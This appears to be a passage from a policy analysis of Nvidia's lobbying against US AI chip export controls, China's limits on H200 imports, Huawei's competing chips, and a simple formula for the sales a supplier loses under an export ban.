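The 2022 figure comes from CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped big tech rack up victories during first year*. The 2023 figure is Issue One's $6.19 million total since December 2022 minus the figures for the other years. The 2026 figure comes from Newspim's *엔비디아, 역대급 로비에도* (2026), a Korean news report that cites the monitoring group OpenSecrets. Nvidia had spent $3.46 million by the same point in 2025, according to ICCR, an investor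 group that campaigns on corporate responsibility, so its year-to-date spending has risen by about a third.

Nvidia spent little on lobbying for two years after the first controls. It could get around them by redesigning its chips, without official approval, until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. The new rules were partly meant to stop sales of chips that companies had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits, according to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news article. Lobbying became more attractive once the H20 chip also needed a licence. But other AI companies also lobbied more in 2025, and Nvidia's filings cover subjects such as 6G networks and quantum computing, so not all of the increase in Nvidia's lobbying was about China.

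The sums are small for a company of Nvidia's size. Meta spent more than $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Amazon more than $17 million, according to Business Standard's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026). If Nvidia makes about $13,500 on each H200 it sells to China after the tariff, as estimated above, selling 370 chips would cover its 2025 lobbying. Nvidia could easily afford to spend more, so it presumably thinks extra lobbyists would not help much.

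The filings leave out several other ways of gaining influence. According to ICCR, they exclude lobbying of state governments, and Nvidia does not disclose how much of its trade association payments goes to lobbying. The filings also exclude gifts. According to Hendrix, Senator Warren said at the December hearing that Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and $1 million to dine with him, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards the White House ballroom. That pledge is five times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025. In August 2026 Nvidia set up a political action committee, which will pass employees' donations to candidates of both parties, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*.

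Nvidia also works through the Semiconductor Industry Association, which spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, has sat on the association's board since 2018. A former official of the association told CBS News that Teter came to dominate the group, and that Nvidia would not even let it acknowledge the government's security concerns. The source is anonymous and may have a grievance. Still, Olson would expect the member with the most to gain to take over the group's lobbying.

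Huang's access to the president may have mattered more than any of this. He met Trump on 3 December 2025, five days before the H200 announcement, and met Republican senators in private the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Portfolio's *Kiszivárgott* (2025) reported that, in an interview released that day, he said administration officials had always been available when he called. CBS News' sources said Teter was in regular contact with Lutnick and Kessler, and sometimes called them several times a day. Nvidia also asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views on the proposed H200 licence terms, though it is unclear whether their advice changed anything, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

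### The suppliers' arguments

Suppliers make four main arguments for looser rules. The first is that sales to China pay for research, so a ban would eventually make the United States lose its technical lead. But Nvidia is not short of money for research. In September 2026 it added $150 billion to its share buyback programme, leaving $235 billion available, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. A better version of the argument is that a smaller market gives even a rich company less reason to do research, because it expects to sell less of what it develops. That is right in principle, but Chinese customers provide only about 7% of Nvidia's revenue, so the effect is probably small. It could be larger for equipment makers, which depend more on China.

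Suppliers also argue that bans create rivals by protecting Huawei at home. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article that mostly favours controls, calls this the strongest argument against them. The best reply is that Beijing's import limits protect Huawei whatever Washington licenses. The argument could also hurt suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Their sales help Chinese chipmakers most directly, so a government that wanted to hold those chipmakers back might allow chip sales to China but block equipment sales.

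The third argument is that China should remain dependent on American technology, including the software that developers use with Nvidia's chips. Huang and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, called this the best way to keep China in check, according to 정, in *미 의회 ‘첨단 AI칩 對중국 판매 제한’ 추진…엔비디아, 저지 로비전*, a Korean summary of New York Times reporting. But dependence gives Washington power over China only if Washington is willing to cut off the supply at some point, which the people who make this argument usually oppose. Continued sales could still bring in money and help American companies set technical standards, though some of this benefit exists without exports to China, because Chinese companies that rent Nvidia's chips abroad already use its software.

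Finally, suppliers say that the controls don't work. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. If that is because China still gets Nvidia's chips, the argument conflicts with Nvidia's complaints about lost revenue. Nvidia also earns money from smuggled and rented chips, so if these already met Chinese demand, there would be no $50 billion market to regain. Either they meet only part of the demand, or Chinese chips are filling the gap, in which case Nvidia's complaint is really about competition. It was also hard for Nvidia to argue that its chips were getting through, because Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. He conceded in December 2026 that some chips had reached China.

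### Who lobbies for controls

Several groups lobby for chip controls, although Olson's theory suggests that few people would. Security officials are paid to think about threats to the whole country, so they do not have the ordinary citizen's reason to leave the work to others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio both tried to limit China's access to chips, according to *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint.

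These officials have reason to doubt that a chip will stay in commercial use. In 2025 an Nvidia spokesman defended the H20 as a commercial product, not a military one. But a Chinese company reportedly used Nvidia A800s to train AI for a satellite that Iran later used in attacks on American bases, according to ČT24's *Republikáni se staví proti Trumpovi kvůli Nvidii i prohraným volbám*. Nvidia said it had supplied the chips in line with the rules of the time. That may well be true, but it suggests that the rules were too loose.

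Members of Congress can also gain from supporting controls, because being tough on China is popular in both parties. After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, they had a further reason to attack Trump's policy before the 2028 presidential election.

Some companies have a commercial interest in controls. Anthropic, an American AI developer that has publicly supported restrictions on chip exports, competes with Chinese developers that need those chips. It spent $2.1 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, almost as much as Nvidia's $2.2 million, and the subjects it reported included the export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Both totals also cover many other subjects.

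American cloud companies want first access to Nvidia's newest chips. Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill that would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. They may be unreliable allies for a coalition, because they would have much less reason to care about sales to China if Nvidia could make enough chips for everyone.

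The benefits of denying a licence are therefore more concentrated than in the example of $10 per citizen. Nvidia still has more at stake in any one licence than its opponents do, but those opponents include some of its largest customers.

### Three bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act would limit the administration's freedom to loosen the rules. Supporters have tried to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, thinks Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it because he needs the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

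| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 | Supporters | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Congress left it out of the defence bill in December 2025 | Senator Banks, Microsoft, Amazon, AI safety advocates | Nvidia, the White House |
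| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad | Congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the new defence bill | Senator Warren and other members of both parties | Nvidia and AMD, which want changes |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad | Congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the new defence bill | Senators Banks and Warren, Representative Mast | Nvidia and AMD |

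Nvidia argued that the GAIN AI Act was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. Huang nevertheless called the bill "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era plan to require licences for chip exports worldwide, which Trump dropped in May 2025. If Nvidia already put Americans first, it is hard to see why requiring it to do so would be so harmful. Nvidia's more reasonable complaint was that the bill's wording was broad enough to restrict sales to countries with close ties to China.

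A month after Congress dropped the bill, BIS made exporters of the H200 certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. Nvidia therefore faced a condition similar to the bill's, but one that BIS can interpret or withdraw on its own.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Banks accused Nvidia at the December 2026 hearing of spending $5 million to defeat his bill. That was roughly Nvidia's entire federal lobbying budget for 2025, which also covered other subjects, including state regulation of AI. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill.

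An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that the kind of tracking in the Chip Security Act was untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can track where its chips are. The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, although software that a customer agrees to run may be easier to defeat than a mechanism built into the chip.

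The original House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked them by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. It would have been a weak check on a determined president, who could veto the resolution unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override the veto.

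The later versions ban some sales outright. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft that permanently bans selling China the most advanced chips, whereas Eastland, writing a few days later, describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips. Trump has said he would allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, so a ban that ended after 18 months would block only sales he already says he will not allow.

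By 4 December, House and Senate leaders and Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the two surviving bills and the MATCH Act in the defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65%.

### Did the lobbying work?

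The H200 approval is the best evidence that Nvidia's lobbying worked. According to Mint, US officials said that Rubio and Bessent were preparing stricter controls and believed Trump agreed with them, but the policy changed suddenly after Huang called Trump and recommended the sales. Some of these officials may have been on the losing side, which would give them a reason to blame the call rather than concede that the other side had a better argument. But the account is specific, and it fits the timing of Huang's visit to Washington.

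Even so, Huang may have been lobbying officials who were already receptive. Lutnick saw merit in his argument about keeping China dependent, Sacks had repeatedly suggested more sales, and Trump wanted good relations with Xi. Trump may also have had a financial motive independent of Huang's lobbying. Warren said at the hearing that Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. Huang said he was not aware of it, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

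Lobbying could also explain the H20 reversal of July 2025, since Nvidia wanted the licences and got them. But Lutnick said Washington traded the licences for rare-earth magnets, which explains the reversal at least as well. The two explanations may both be true, if Nvidia's lobbying helped make Washington willing to trade the H20 licences.

It is harder to explain why Trump kept refusing Blackwell sales, since Nvidia lobbied him for both chips and would probably have earned much more from Blackwell than from the H200. Huang may have been able to persuade Trump to allow an older chip but not to give up what Trump regarded as America's lead. Another possible explanation is that Nvidia asked for Blackwell to make the H200 look like a compromise, but this would treat refusals as well as approvals as evidence that lobbying works, so no decision could count against it.

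The November 2026 rule on rented computing power also doesn't fit the lobbying explanation well. BIS tightened the rules just after the quarter in which Nvidia's lobbying spending first exceeded $2 million. It did so during the 11 days when Huang was not chief executive, so perhaps his personal influence had been holding the rule back. But according to Eastland, the Commerce Department acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and officials had probably been working on such a complicated rule since well before Huang resigned.

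Two lobbying efforts in Congress suggest that the White House's position mattered more than Nvidia's spending. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House both lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, and it failed. In 2026 Nvidia spent more and asked the administration to get the new restrictions removed, but the White House signalled that it would support some of them, and congressional leaders agreed to include them. The comparison is imperfect because the scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset also turned many members against Nvidia in late 2026.

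This is weak evidence about lobbying in general because it concerns one company, whose chief executive got on well with a president who makes many decisions personally. Reporters are also more likely to hear about calls that changed policy than about calls that did nothing. A supplier without such access might fail with the same arguments, and Nvidia might fail under another president. AMD's success adds little evidence, since it got permission to sell its MI308 and MI325X alongside Nvidia's chips and may simply have benefited from Nvidia's efforts.

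Nvidia also has influence that has little to do with lobbying. It lost about $1 trillion in market value after Huang resigned, which pulled down American share prices, and Trump then pressed the board to bring him back. A president who worries about the stock market has a reason to protect Nvidia even if the company never lobbies him. Other members of a coalition could be more exposed to this problem than the United States, because TSMC and Samsung are even larger relative to the economies of Taiwan and South Korea.

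## Has China stopped needing foreign AI chips?

Huang's lobbying probably helped Nvidia win permission to sell H200s to China, but Beijing has let in so few of the chips that the permission has been worth little. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A drop like that can happen because customers no longer want the product or because their government won't let them have it.

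If a foreign chip exporter loses most of its Chinese customers, they may no longer need its AI chips, or their government may have ordered them to buy worse domestic ones. If they no longer need the chips, the exporter would have to cut prices to sell its remaining stock and would have little hope of winning them back. If they are following an order, they would pay extra for smuggled foreign chips and would return to the exporter if the government soon reversed the order. If the government waited ten years, domestic chipmakers might be making good chips by then.

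In late 2026, Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, but Beijing was restricting imports, partly to give domestic chipmakers customers and time to improve.

### Beijing's limits on imports

Beijing began to discourage purchases of the H20 almost as soon as Washington promised to license it. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over the chip in July 2025. Beijing also barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, which guaranteed domestic chipmakers some customers regardless of what private companies preferred.

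China's policy on the H200 was less consistent. In January 2026 it reportedly agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). The first sizeable deliveries did not reach the mainland until the summer. Each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

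In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of Nvidia chips for training AI models. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. They wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, which means running a model after training. The technology publication The Information reported these details, which are cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

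By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington had cleared each of them to buy. Chinese regulators told companies that they could ship other H200s to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, and use them there, according to The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026). This was a small concession. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts before cooling, and Tom's Hardware doubts that Hong Kong could power them.

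Beijing has allowed in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while trying to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. These exceptions suggest that officials think Chinese companies still need Nvidia, since they would otherwise have no reason to let in any H200s. They also suggest that security isn't the only concern, because officials who worried only about hidden vulnerabilities in American chips would presumably keep them out of training too.

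### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong?

Reuters' sources did not say who owned the 600,000 or so H200s waiting in Hong Kong, but Nvidia's sales figures narrow down the possibilities.

Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China between late April and late October came to at most $3.3 billion. At about $27,000 each, that would be at most 122,000 H200s. The number would be lower if some of the sales were of other Hopper chips, and Financial Express points out that Nvidia did not give a separate figure for the H200.

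If, say, five large Chinese companies had each received about 10,000 chips, then 50,000 of the chips Nvidia had sold would have been on the mainland and at most 72,000 in Hong Kong. Nvidia would not yet have sold the other 528,000 or so. This fits an August Financial Times report, cited by Tom's Hardware, that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s made largely for Chinese customers.

So Nvidia probably still owned most of the stock. Chinese companies or their server makers probably bought the rest between late April and late October 2026. Some chips could also have belonged to middlemen who bought them in other countries, in which case Nvidia would have recorded the sales in those countries.

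Nvidia does not seem to have given up on selling its H200 inventory. If each chip costs Nvidia a quarter of its price, 500,000 of them cost about $3.4 billion, and its $400 million charge for excess H200s covered only about an eighth of that. Nvidia can offer the H200 to customers outside China, which it could not easily do with the H20, so it risks less if Beijing refuses the H200.

### What Chinese companies can make

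Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese AI chips. The most advanced, the 950DT, was not due until the last quarter of 2026, so the older 910C is a better comparison with the H200. The performance figures below are the manufacturers' own ratings.

| | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia H200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power (TPP) | About 12,800 | About 15,800 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,200 gigabytes a second | 4,800 gigabytes a second |
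| Volume | About 750,000 Huawei AI chips, presumably a year | About 600,000 in Hong Kong alone |

TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 910C performs about 800 trillion, which gives it 81% of the H200's computing power, but it has only 67% of the H200's memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters a lot for inference because the chip has to keep reading the model from memory as it generates an answer.

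The Huawei volume figure is the least reliable in the table. James takes it from an unconfirmed leak, and it may include chips better or worse than the 910C. If all the chips matched the 910C, a year of Huawei's output would provide about as much computing power as the H200s in Hong Kong that Beijing was keeping out.

Huawei is ByteDance's largest domestic AI chip supplier, followed by its smaller competitors Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Iluvatar doubled its deliveries to ByteDance in 2026, to 100,000 chips, partly by supplying chips it had reserved for its own use.

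Huawei's 950PR sold for about 80,000 yuan in September 2026 and the 910C for about 110,000. At those prices, 750,000 chips would bring in $9 billion to $12 billion, or roughly 18% to 25% of China's AI chip market, which The Standard values at $50 billion. Huang's claim that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero was nearly true for data-centre chips between the H20 ban of April 2025 and the summer of 2026. But the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the quarter to October would be about 19% of quarterly sales in a market that size, so Nvidia briefly recovered a share similar to Huawei's before it stopped shipping.

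Huawei has moved the launch of its 960DT chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and expects each generation to have roughly twice the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei also plans to connect as many as 100,000 chips in one cluster to make up for each chip's weakness. That can work if the buyer has enough electricity and chips, but Huawei has trouble making enough chips.

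Part of the trouble is fabrication yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Without EUV machines, Chinese plants need extra DUV passes, and each one can spoil the chip. Huawei does not publish the yield of its AI processors, but there are figures for HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, the type used in the H200, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. SK Hynix gets about 70%. At a yield of 25%, CXMT would have to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones.

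CXMT can afford the waste, since it made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But it earns that money from ordinary memory, on which it had a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of the year. Every wafer it uses for HBM is one it can't sell as ordinary memory, so it may need pressure or subsidies from Beijing to make much HBM. In November 2026 no Chinese company could produce HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

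Chinese chipmakers have relied on grey-market HBM, which typically costs several times what buyers abroad pay, and they have passed the cost on. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (over $37,000) for the 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. An H200 costs about $27,000. When Huawei announced the 950 series in 2025, it promised about half the H200's speed in 8-bit operations, though the new chips can also use a 4-bit format that the H200 lacks. Many Chinese companies would surely choose the H200 if they were free to.

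The need to rework software also holds Chinese chips back. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but it will use them to run its models and still depends largely on Nvidia for training. The order is still large, at $6 billion if each chip costs 250,000 yuan.

### Evidence of unmet demand

Servers with eight H200s were on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $900,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, or $112,500 per chip including its share of the server. If Chinese companies no longer wanted the H200, its price there should have fallen.

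EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the figure came from one person and was a quote rather than a completed sale. A university procurement result of 21 October, a more reliable kind of source, listed two H200 cards at a lower price of 437,350 yuan each (about $65,600), or 2.4 times Nvidia's usual price. Per unit of TPP, the university was willing to pay about three times as much for the H200 as it would have paid for the 910C.

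Two cards are a tiny sample, and unofficial sellers charge extra for the risk. AI computing also became scarcer in other countries, so the price might have risen even without import limits. But a worldwide shortage cannot explain why 600,000 of the same chips were sitting just across the border from Shenzhen.

The orders for the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that US rules still allow Nvidia to sell to China, are larger but harder to interpret. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, or over $35 billion in total, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, while Nvidia expected to make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027.

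Nvidia will earn far less than $35 billion from these orders. It told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested. For the three companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Customers who expect a shortage also tend to order more than they need. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has a good reason to ask for a million. Beijing could also block the imports.

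The change in demand is better evidence than the size of the orders. In mid-2025 Nvidia launched a similar card, the RTX 6000D, and large Chinese companies showed little interest. They thought it was too expensive for what it could do and hoped Washington would allow something better. Beijing was already discouraging purchases from Nvidia, which may have put them off too. A little over a year later they wanted millions of cards with about the same performance, so their alternatives must have got worse or their need for computing power must have grown.

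They also wanted the cards mainly for inference, which Beijing was trying to reserve for Chinese chips, so domestic suppliers evidently could not meet demand even there. Companies' reliance on foreign data centres also suggests that domestic supply fell short. When BIS tightened its rules on rented computing power in November, Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the change "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

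### Did denial cause the substitution?

China had a policy of import substitution, the replacement of foreign products with domestic ones, long before the AI chip controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. The following year, its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to raise the domestic share of core components and materials to 70% by 2025. Cambricon started in 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. Suppliers say that denying China chips pushes it into import substitution, but the AI chip controls can't have caused any of these steps.

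Export controls may have sped up China's investment in its own chip industry. A second national fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019, 47% more than the first, and a third raised 344 billion in 2024, 69% more than the second. The increase was larger after the controls, but not dramatically, and Beijing might have expanded the third fund anyway. The comparison also understates the overall effect of American pressure, because the United States had already acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei by the time of the second fund. These funds are only part of what China invests in chips.

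The export controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers more by bringing them customers than by attracting funding. While Chinese internet companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips, they had little reason to use a domestic chip that was slower and needed new software. Subsidizing Huawei's design work could not easily make ByteDance want its chips. Once Washington cut off the better chips, Huawei had large customers who would pay for its products and report their faults.

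In 2025 and 2026, Beijing limited imports of the H20 and H200 after Washington had licensed them, so allowing sales again does not bring back the old market. The original controls may still be to blame, because China has lost its supply once and has good reason to fear losing it again.

Roger Dassen, chief financial officer of the lithography supplier ASML, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, said that Chinese companies without access to some of ASML's tools would get "a lot more motivation" but would still have a very long way to go (Asianet Newsable, 2026). He also said that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and lacked motivation (Caixin, 2026, *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单*).

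ASML wants to persuade legislators that a ban would create rivals, but it also wants to persuade investors that no serious rivals are coming. Both claims could be true, but the second weakens the first as an argument against a ban. If Chinese companies need a decade or more to catch up even when highly motivated, a ban would hold back Chinese chipmaking for most of that time. The argument against a ban would be stronger if China were close to catching up. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, expects domestic lithography to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. But he was speaking to the Global Times, a state newspaper with good reason to print optimistic forecasts, and "more competitive" could mean much less than matching ASML.

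Refusing to sell China finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but refusing to sell them equipment makes it harder for them to meet that demand. The high prices and shortages of Chinese chips in 2026 suggest that the limits on equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were working. A coalition that withheld only finished chips would encourage China to switch to domestic chips and do little to slow the switch.

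### What a permanent loss would change

A coalition denying China AI chips would face the most pressure from its suppliers when denial was most effective, because both the suppliers' lost sales and the harm to China would shrink as Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's. Suppose Chinese companies would spend $50 billion a year on Nvidia's chips if they had no good alternative. If domestic chips could replace a fifth of that, Nvidia would still have $40 billion a year in sales to lobby for, and China would badly miss the chips. If they could replace nine-tenths, Nvidia would have only $5 billion a year at stake, and China would hardly notice the refusal.

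Nvidia could lose most of its reason to lobby before China stops needing foreign chips, however. Suppose $40 billion of the $50 billion would go on chips for inference and $10 billion on chips for training. If Chinese chips took over inference first, Nvidia would lose four-fifths of the potential sales that give it a reason to lobby, while China would still need foreign chips to train its most advanced models. That would suit a coalition trying to slow down training, and Beijing's import rules push the market in that direction. The RTX orders suggest that this shift was still far from complete in October 2026.

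Beijing could lift its limits at any time, so they are not yet a permanent loss. While they last, American permission to sell the H200 is worth less to Nvidia, which should reduce its interest in lobbying Washington for more such permissions. But 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would give Nvidia a reason to keep its licences in case Beijing lifts the limits.

Most other countries could not follow China's example, since they have no chipmaker like Huawei and no market large enough to support one. They might buy from Huawei instead. The Straits Times reports that it is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. For now, every chip Huawei exports is one fewer for Chinese customers who can't get enough. If Huawei ever makes more chips than Chinese customers need, a coalition without China would find it much harder to deny chips to anyone else.

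## Does demand elsewhere make up for the lost sales?

In late 2026 Chinese companies wanted far more Nvidia chips than they could get, but so did companies in many other countries. When a supplier cannot make enough for everyone, a ban on selling to some customers may only change who gets the chips. The opportunity cost of selling a chip to China is the value of the best alternative sale that the supplier gives up. If another customer is waiting, a supplier that loses the Chinese sale can sell the chip to that customer instead.

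### A formula for lost sales

Let K be the number of chips a supplier can make in a year, P the number that permitted buyers want, and X the number that refused buyers want. Without a ban, the supplier sells K or P + X, whichever is smaller. With a ban, it sells K or P, whichever is smaller. The difference is its loss, L:

L = min(X, max(0, K − P))

If permitted buyers want at least as many chips as the supplier can make (P ≥ K), the supplier loses no sales. Otherwise, it has capacity for K − P more chips after serving them, and it loses either that many sales or the number the refused buyers wanted, whichever is smaller.

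Suppose a supplier can make 100 chips, permitted buyers want 110, and buyers refused under an export ban want 20. The supplier sells 100 chips with or without the ban, so it loses no sales. If permitted buyers want only 85, it sells 85 with the ban and would sell 100 without it, so it loses 15 sales. The loss is less than the 20 chips the refused buyers wanted because the supplier could have made only 15 for them after filling the permitted orders.

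The formula counts chips and leaves out their prices. A supplier with 100 chips to sell can charge more when buyers want 130 than when they want 110.

It also has to be applied to each product separately. For the H20, P was close to zero even while customers outside China were waiting for newer chips, so nearly every refused order was a loss.

Parts and factory capacity can be stranded in the same way. In January 2026 Nvidia expected Chinese orders for more than a million H200s, and its suppliers were working at full capacity to start deliveries in March. Chinese customs then blocked the chips and the suppliers stopped making components for them, according to Mediafax's *China a blocat cipurile Nvidia H200*, which cites Reuters. An American ban could have caused the same stoppage.

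Finally, K is fixed only in the short run. A company that expected to sell freely to China would have ordered more factory capacity years earlier, so a ban can slow its growth even in a year when L is zero.

### Nvidia's results in late 2026

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, roughly double that of a year earlier, and licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2% of it. After stopping those shipments, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, including none from data-centre computing in China. The forecast could be wrong by 3% either way, or $3.9 billion, which is more than the $2.4 billion of China sales it had given up.

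Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion overstates its growth because the next quarter has an extra week. Over the usual 13 weeks, the forecast would be about $121 billion, an increase of $5 billion. That increase is still twice the licensed China sales.

The halt might still have cost Nvidia money, because it could have had both the growth elsewhere and the China sales. If Nvidia kept to the licence condition that protects American buyers' supply, it sold China only H200s that American buyers did not want. Stopping those shipments then cost it up to $2.4 billion a quarter, unless buyers in other countries wanted the chips. The loss on this older chip is probably real but small for a company of Nvidia's size.

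The newer chips are different because demand for Nvidia's products still exceeds supply, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports. If Washington had allowed Blackwell sales to China that quarter, Nvidia would have had to divert most of the chips from other customers' orders. Huang's estimates of a Chinese market worth $50 billion or $100 billion a year are therefore a poor measure of what Nvidia was losing in late 2026, though they better indicate how large the company could have become if it had been able to plan for that market.

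### ASML's queue

ASML says the supply it has planned for 2027 and 2028 will not meet demand, and Caixin reported in October 2026 that ASML had begun discussing orders for 2030. If the shortage includes EUV machines, the long-standing refusal to allow their sale to China costs ASML almost nothing at present, because a machine for a Chinese plant would mean one fewer for TSMC or Samsung.

ASML's losses from a wider ban on DUV machines are harder to estimate, because a company-wide shortage does not mean that every model is in short supply. Suppose Chinese chipmakers want 40 of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML can make in 2026, and everyone else wants 105. A ban would reduce ASML's sales by 25 machines, even if demand for its EUV machines exceeded supply.

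ASML also cannot easily replace its servicing revenue from China. If a government stopped it from maintaining machines there, it could send the engineers elsewhere, but its other customers already have people to look after their machines. Unless engineers were scarce, ASML would lose most of this revenue.

### Jefferies and Nvidia on the November rule

Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power would lead to $44 billion to $62 billion in lost data-centre revenue, but Nvidia's Kress said it would have no effect because of the backlog of demand for chips such as Vera Rubin. The Vanguard USA (2026) and UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* both take the Jefferies estimate from TechCrunch, and neither explains how Jefferies calculated it.

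Nvidia's forecasts allow a comparison of the two claims. Its revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 was $81.6 billion, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Wird Nvidia den größten Umsatzsprung aller Zeiten hinlegen?* (2026). Adding the next two quarters and the $130 billion forecast for the fourth gives about $424 billion for the year. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75% in fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. That would bring it to $741 billion.

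Supply limits that forecast. Nvidia had earlier indicated that its revenue would roughly double if it could make enough to meet demand, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls*. Doubling would bring revenue to $847 billion, so customers would want $106 billion more than Nvidia could deliver.

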